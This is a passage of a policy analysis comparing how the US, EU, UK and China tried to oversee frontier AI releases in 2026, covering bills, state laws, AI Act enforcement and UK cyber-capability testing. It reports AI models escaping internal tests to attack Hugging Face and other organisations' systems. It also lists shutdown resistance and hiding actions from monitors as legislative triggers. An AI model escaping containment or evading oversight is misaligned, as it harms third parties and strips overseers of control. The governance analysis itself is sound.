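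This duty could apply before a release, because a developer must report a dangerous capability whether or not the model is on sale. If a company's testers found such a capability three weeks before launch, Commerce would know about it with at least two weeks left. If the report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

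However, the bill gives nobody the power to delay the launch. It also bars governments from using a report to regulate the developer, but lets them use it to prevent a threat to national security or public safety. The bar on regulatory use should make companies more candid. But an official who used a report to justify holding back a model could expect a dispute over whether that was regulation or prevention. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran as the bill's only sponsor.

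#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new version adds cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk and creates a power to stop a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill also cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

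Under the FRONTIER Act, the biggest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their precautions continuously. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

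The Secretary could then issue a provisional order. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires him to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent for that. The order must describe the danger and set out the conditions for ending the restriction. It can be narrow, for instance restricting only certain users or uses. Congress would receive a copy within three days. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

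Suppose the Secretary serves an order without warning on 1 March, and the developer asks for a hearing the next day. The Secretary then has until 1 April to rule. At the hearing, he must justify the order and show the developer the information he relied on. If he rules against the developer and issues a final order on 1 April, it can last until 30 June, and he can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge the order in federal court from 1 April, or earlier only if it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional.

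That delay is the bill's biggest weakness. A provisional order can last 45 days, and the shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19, so a future Secretary could take a model offline for as long as Lutnick did and lift the order without ever having to defend it to a judge. The developer would at least get a specific written explanation, which Anthropic said it did not get in June, and, if the problem could be fixed, a list of ways to fix it.

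The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should stop officials from improvising with older laws, but only when they act because of such a risk. Lutnick's letter in June cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get Anthropic's models, and a future Secretary could cite the same danger to argue that the export rules still apply. A court might look beyond the stated reason, since the limit covers any action taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk.

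#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran presented their bill as a response to the summer's events. Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order them to do so in proportion to the danger. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. An answer would be due within five days, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Ignoring the order could cost $20 million a day.

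Despite its sponsors' description, the bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5. The Secretary can act only after a "covered incident", such as a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. None of these covers what Amazon's researchers had shown, which was that a person could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

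The Hugging Face attack fits better, but the bill excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's models were undergoing internal tests when they broke out. The government could argue that a model attacking another company's servers is no longer in a controlled test.

#### The Senate talks

In September Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. Reuters reported that the negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts. The senators had not settled whether a judge would have to approve a block before it took effect. That requirement would give developers better protection than under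 the FRONTIER Act, but officials would have to move more slowly.

The draft Senate AI bill would also override some state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

### Letters and hearings after June

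On 4 August Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues asked the administration to explain its handling of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and its standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that outside groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar request about the unpublished framework.

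At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed making companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly, and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Such a law would give developers a financial reason to delay a dangerous model, but would leave the decision to them.

Democratic leaders of House committees also asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies could ignore the request, because the minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas.

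### What the elections change

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From 3 January 2027 they will control committees and be able to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the many investigations lawmakers have promised.

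Subpoenas may have an effect sooner than legislation. A congressional committee could demand the seven-page review framework and the 28 messages about trusted partners that officials refused to give Protect Democracy. Agencies cannot use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold records from Congress. The White House could still claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some internal advice confidential, but that claim would be weaker for letters sent to companies.

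Passing a law will be much harder. Every bill from the current Congress has to start again in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. On the November figures, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists three Republican sponsors.

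AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that Trump has opposed anything that might slow the industry. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* mentions that route but warns that many proposals may still fail before the 2028 elections.

Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan many AI bills, but National Law Review finds that they are also divided over licensing, liability, taxes and a federal charter for AI companies like the one for banks. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

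Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework in October that would require independent auditors to verify that a developer meets federal safety standards before it releases a covered model. The framework is an outline, so it does not yet settle what happens when a model fails its audit.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model, so California may get no advance warning.

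A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the text on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, risks that a federal review before launch could easily miss. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

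New York's RAISE Act has similar publication duties but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents: 72 hours. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not have used it in 2026.

Neither law lets a state stop a release, and SB 53 played no visible part in the decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. SB 53 may not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control, even if no one was hurt.

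Illinois followed California and New York by passing its own frontier safety bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 9 September, California became the first state to set rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. OpenAI supported the law, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

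### Federal efforts to override state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and called for a bill to override them. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order can succeed only if courts strike them down, states give in to the financial pressure, or Congress overrides them.

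In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in its budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. None of the House's 2026 proposals got past committee. The June draft could have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act targets the same three laws but is narrower. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but they could still protect children and enforce general consumer law.

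National Law Review argues that the elections make a federal override of state laws much less likely, because Democrats usually want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. It predicts that state laws will remain the standard companies have to meet. The Justice Department can still challenge those laws in court until Trump leaves office in January 2029.

### Regulators with older powers

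The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A company might deceive customers, for example, by advertising a safeguard it knows does not work. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

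These demands can reveal a good deal about how a company prepares a model, but they don't require the company to notify the FTC of a launch or wait for approval. The agency can in principle ask a court to stop a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury, even if nobody has been hurt yet. But it would first have to learn of the model and gather evidence, and in October it was still collecting documents and testimony for the inquiry it began in the summer.

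State attorneys general are also suing over products already in use. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

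The suits concern a service that has been public since November 2022, and the harms they describe differ from the hacking skills that worried officials in June. Proving that a chatbot contributed to a suicide also requires a victim, records and probably years in court, none of which a government has when it must judge a model in three weeks.

Such cases can still affect later releases. A settlement might require OpenAI to test new models for harm to children before releasing them publicly, and Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models.

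## Were the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries better prepared?

The European Union and the United Kingdom were each better prepared than the United States in one important respect. The European Union had a law on frontier models in April 2026, but could not yet enforce it. The United Kingdom had specialists who published a test of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of its announcement, but it had no power to delay or stop a release. Both depended on American companies to show them new models, and in June their users lost access because of a letter from Washington.

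### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and in Biden's order. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS saw little doubt that Mythos would qualify, since the Act's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles) mention offensive hacking skills as a systemic risk.

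A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not ended. It must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The systemic risks include help with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, cyber offences, harmful manipulation, and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

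A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, gives more detail. CMS explains that signatories must complete a full assessment of systemic risk two weeks before they put a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. But the company itself decides whether it is. Farrell (2026) points out in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the Act requires checks before sale for some AI systems used in hiring or policing, but has no equivalent for the most powerful general-purpose models.

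Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, mainly through the EU AI Office. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model for evaluation.

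On paper, this is a much better arrangement than the one US officials had in June. The powers come from a statute that companies can read, one authority uses them, and the EU's courts can review the fines. The weak point is staff. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. That is fewer than the roughly 43 specialists CAISI could afford if it bought no computing time, even though the AI Office has a whole law to enforce.

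### Why the Act did not help in April

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners and did not put it on general sale in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act applied at all. CMS found no clear answer on whether the Act would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Farrell was more optimistic, arguing that the Act applies from the earliest stage of training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. But Anthropic had just announced that it did not intend to make this model generally available.

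Even a clear answer would have changed little that month, because the Commission's enforcement powers were almost four months away, although the duties had applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission could have designated Mythos as a systemic risk, but CMS doubted that this would be productive. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Commission had met the company four or five times by May and had not used that power.

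The EU therefore had to ask for access like anyone else. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that Europe's cybersecurity rules were not ready for such tools and called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once the August powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access."

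An agreement in principle came sooner. Anthropic met Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The Commission confirmed only that it had held productive meetings about possible future access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026). ENISA did not have the model yet because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On 12 June, a US Commerce Department letter required a licence for any foreign national to use the newer Mythos 5, so Anthropic could not have freely shared that model with ENISA for the rest of the month.

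ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it, five months after the first Mythos announcement and 39 days after the Commission's powers began. The Next Web presents this as one of the first signs of the AI Act working as intended. That may be right, because Anthropic knew the Commission could soon demand access. But the Commission has not said whether this pressure made a difference, and in the June agreement Anthropic had already accepted the idea of giving access, two months before anyone could compel it.

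ENISA also does not enforce the Act. As a Glasswing partner, it can look for flaws in European systems and help repair them, but it cannot restrict the model. Neither side has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received or how strong the safeguards are. It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found something alarming.

### The EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in response to the summer's containment failures, when models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. Learning of a problem early and privately puts officials in a fairly good position, though in this case the damage had already happened.

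On 9 October Virkkunen convened the panel of independent scientists that advises on the Act, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office sent each company two requests and had the replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

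The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. A December start would come about five months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. That pace may be reasonable for establishing what went wrong and whom to fine, but it is far too slow for deciding on a launch three weeks away. The Commission might move faster if a model on sale posed an urgent danger.

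The companies may argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack reached a real company, but OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the laboratory, so the attack does not fit this definition well.

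A Commission official read the Act differently, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy, because the public has an interest in a test once it harms somebody outside it. The Act's text gives the policy less support, because it exempts testing and doesn't say that the exemption ends when a test goes wrong. The Commission has asked the companies whether the breaches affected any organisation in the EU. If they did not, the official's reading would be much weaker.

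People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. That duty would mean little if everything before a launch were exempt. The exemption covers only what comes before a model reaches the market, so this argument should be strongest for models that were already on sale when the developer tested them. It is weakest for unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable.

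If the companies win this argument, the EU will miss models that are not close to launch, as the American review does. A win for the Commission would let it examine how companies contain models that nobody outside has used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of the rules. Neither side has yet had to defend its reading of them in court.

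### Britain's six-day test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test on Mythos Preview in April. One kind was "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The testers averaged the results of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

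These challenges test single skills, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. To test whether models could do that, the institute used The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which it later tested Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money to spend might have done better.

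Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the testers could tell little from the result about its skill with industrial equipment. They also cautioned that its successes were on networks without defenders, which don't show whether it would get into a well-protected company.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Three successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress,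 because no model had completed it before. A government that approved or rejected Mythos Preview based on the April results would have been judging a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners could soon be using under the same name.

Two days after the institute published its April results, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the increased danger and what they should do. The institute had recommended basic precautions such as installing updates promptly, controlling who has access to systems and keeping good logs. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury held urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the regulators started these talks themselves, since no law obliged Anthropic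 to tell them anything. By 16 April, Anthropic was planning to give British financial institutions the model within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)).

Britain's response was probably the best by any government that month. Britain could not have kept Mythos Preview from attackers elsewhere, so it made sense to measure the danger and warn potential victims. The same advice will help against open-weight models that match it later.

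Farrell attributes the UK's speed largely to mundane administrative decisions. The government counts the salaries of UK AISI's technical experts as research spending, which lets it pay them twice the normal civil service rate, and it approves whole classes of jobs at once so that the institute can hire quickly. The experts also had unusually direct access to senior politicians. At the EU AI Office, by contrast, technology specialists had one-year contracts that could be renewed for up to six years in total. The office's lead scientific adviser post was still vacant in April, although applications had opened in late 2024.

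### What happens when a company says no

Developers give UK AISI access to new models voluntarily. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies. Narayan also said the government could regulate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

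The arrangement failed within weeks. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to its Glasswing partners without first giving it to UK AISI, although it did give the model to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, or that only the US government would review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

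One omission doesn't prove a trend, and OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week, a government spokesperson said in a statement carried by Lloyd (2026), in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Putting the models of 2026 side by side shows how much each government's view depended on the developer:

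| Model | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic briefed officials before the announcement | UK AISI published a test within six days | No access in April or May |
| Fable 5 (June) | Officials previewed it | UK AISI looked for jailbreaks before release | No reported preview |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI submitted it for review | UK AISI tested it before public release | ENISA had it within about a week of release |
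| Mythos 5.1 (September) | American testers had it before release | UK AISI did not | ENISA received the older Mythos 5 |

Britain usually saw models before the EU did, although no law required developers to show them. If a developer refused, Britain could only complain, whereas the EU had a remedy by September.

### The British bill and the Manchester Compact

Keir Starmer's Labour government promised comprehensive AI legislation but never introduced it, and neither has Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill with duties proportionate to each system's risks. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers also rejected an emergency power to switch off a model. According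 to the article, the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws, is unlikely before late 2027.

A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would prohibit superintelligent AI, which it defines as a system able to seriously damage the country's security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one has no government backing.

Ministers have given different reasons for waiting. In September, officials threatened AI companies with legislation if they were not open about new models, according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. At the Labour Party conference that month, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there, and declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants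 to lead the world on frontier AI safety* thought Narayan was overstating this. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban, and it would not stop anyone from selling a model in Britain that was trained in California.

The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued on 6 December that companies might withhold their models from Britain if it made independent testing compulsory. He was replying to the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who had just suggested that developers must allow such testing. Reynolds added that having rules and "no one to regulate" was as bad as having companies and no rules (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

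The year's evidence for that fear is mixed. Anthropic kept Mythos from the EU for months, but it also kept the model from nearly everyone else, and the fines that might have deterred it were not yet in force. Once they were, OpenAI gave ENISA its new model within about a week and Anthropic handed over Mythos 5. Neither company has left the EU. Britain has a smaller market, so a developer would lose less by avoiding it, and Reynolds may be right that it should not act alone. But his argument also implies that UK AISI keeps its access only as long as the companies want it to, and that access can lapse quietly, as it did with Mythos 5.1.

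Burnham wants international principles first. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" at the summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI must be used for good and kept from bad actors. UK AISI will draft standards for discussion, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which may help settle who decides in an emergency.

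The proposal followed a letter in which UK AISI warned Burnham that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham accepted that governments might have to act before the summit. But when asked about a domestic bill, he indicated that common principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

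The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, focuses on possible victims of cyberattacks. It would bring data centres under the existing security rules and require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those measures would have been useful in April, but the bill does not regulate the release of AI models.

The compact's prospects depend heavily on the United States. In September Trump told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Norway and Finland are leading a separate effort to draw up global rules, backed by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Burnham did not sign up, though he said the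 British plan would bring such initiatives together. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, suggested that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly to protect UK AISI's special access to American models. If so, Britain's dependence on voluntary access already affects which agreements it is willing to join.

### Allies lose access

The June export controls showed allied governments how little say they had. The Commerce Department's letter covered every foreign national, so its terms applied even to the British testers who had just helped Anthropic check Fable 5's safeguards. When the department began to relax the controls on 26 June, it approved American companies and federal agencies. National Law Review noted in July that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions.

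French President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit in June, over lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that an American government able to cut off access overnight would hurt both the foreign economies that rely on American AI and the developers themselves. A European bank that has lost a model overnight will be more cautious about buying another. Pointing out the harm to developers was shrewd, because it gave executives with influence in Washington a reason to object too.

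In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call*, France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, also treated the episode as a turning point. It said the suspension had made real the "kill switch" that people had often invoked in recent months. The council thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software was unlikely, but called for Europe to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

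National Law Review reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 35, while no other country produced more than eight. The French company Mistral is the only developer outside those two countries consistently described as close to the frontier. Its leading model is a strong open-weight model, but not a frontier one.

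Many national projects also build on foreign models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to Qwen too. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme because Naver had relied on components trained elsewhere. That decision was consistent with the aim of a national programme, but a country that insists on building everything itself will probably have to accept a weaker model for some years.

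A government that only wants a model nobody can switch off can already download one from China. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, but many developers are evidently comfortable with Chinese models. Running an open-weight model on domestic computers protects a country from losing access because of a letter from Washington, but the model is still less capable than Mythos, and the user becomes responsible for the safeguards.

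### China's rules and its export draft

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public in mainland China a service that could influence opinion. This is closer to approval before release than anything in the EU, Britain or the United States. But the measures are largely about content, such as material that the authorities consider subversive, and they exempt models that a company has not offered to the public there. Model weights that developers anywhere can download may not count as a public service under these rules. Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 was, as far as outsiders know, the company's own decision.

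China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

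The draft is more orderly than the American action in June in two ways. The ministry published it before it took effect, and it deals explicitly with remote access, which the Commerce Department's letter left for lawyers to interpret. Under the current draft, China could not do to a foreign user of a Chinese chatbot what the United States did to foreign users of Fable 5. But the list could change before it becomes final, and the Chinese government has other ways to pressure a company. If Beijing tightened the licences for open-weight exports, countries that had turned to Chinese models to escape American control would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get later ones.

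### Law, expertise and leverage

| Ability | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of a model | Voluntary, but usually early | A legal duty to notify, though officials got little early access in 2026 | Voluntary and usually early, until Mythos 5.1 |
| Testing it | Skilled but small CAISI, plus the NSA | A small AI Office; ENISA tests models after release | The largest and quickest public testing body |
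| Deciding who may act | Several offices, with changing roles | The Commission | Nobody, for a release; a new Cabinet committee may coordinate |
| Acting lawfully | Export rules that probably did not cover most users | Power to restrict or recall a model in the EU since August | No power over a release |
| Explaining and reviewing | Private letters and an unpublished framework | Published rules and court review, so far without a decision on any model | Published test results, with no restriction to review |

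Of the three, only the EU has a law written for frontier models that lets officials act against one, and companies know which EU authority they are dealing with. But the EU has not yet used the law to restrict a model, and its powers took effect four months after the release of the model that showed why it might need them. Those powers also apply only within the EU, so a recall there would not protect a European hospital from an attacker using the same model elsewhere.

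Britain had the expertise, as does the United States, which has comparable specialists in CAISI and very likely better ones in the NSA. But British testers published their findings within a week, and ministers acted on them. The American officials who shut down Fable 5 in June do not seem to have waited for their own testers.

The United States had by far the most leverage, because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies and the US government can reach their staff and weights directly. That is why an unpublished letter with doubtful legal support affected a model more in one evening than the AI Act has since it became law. China's leverage comes from being the main supplier of models that nobody can switch off. The EU's comes from its market, which is valuable enough that both American companies signed the EU's code and answered its questions. That leverage might be enough to get a safeguard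 changed or an auditor admitted, but neither it nor what Britain's testers knew about Fable 5 could have kept the model running in June.

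## How does a one-off intervention become a precedent?

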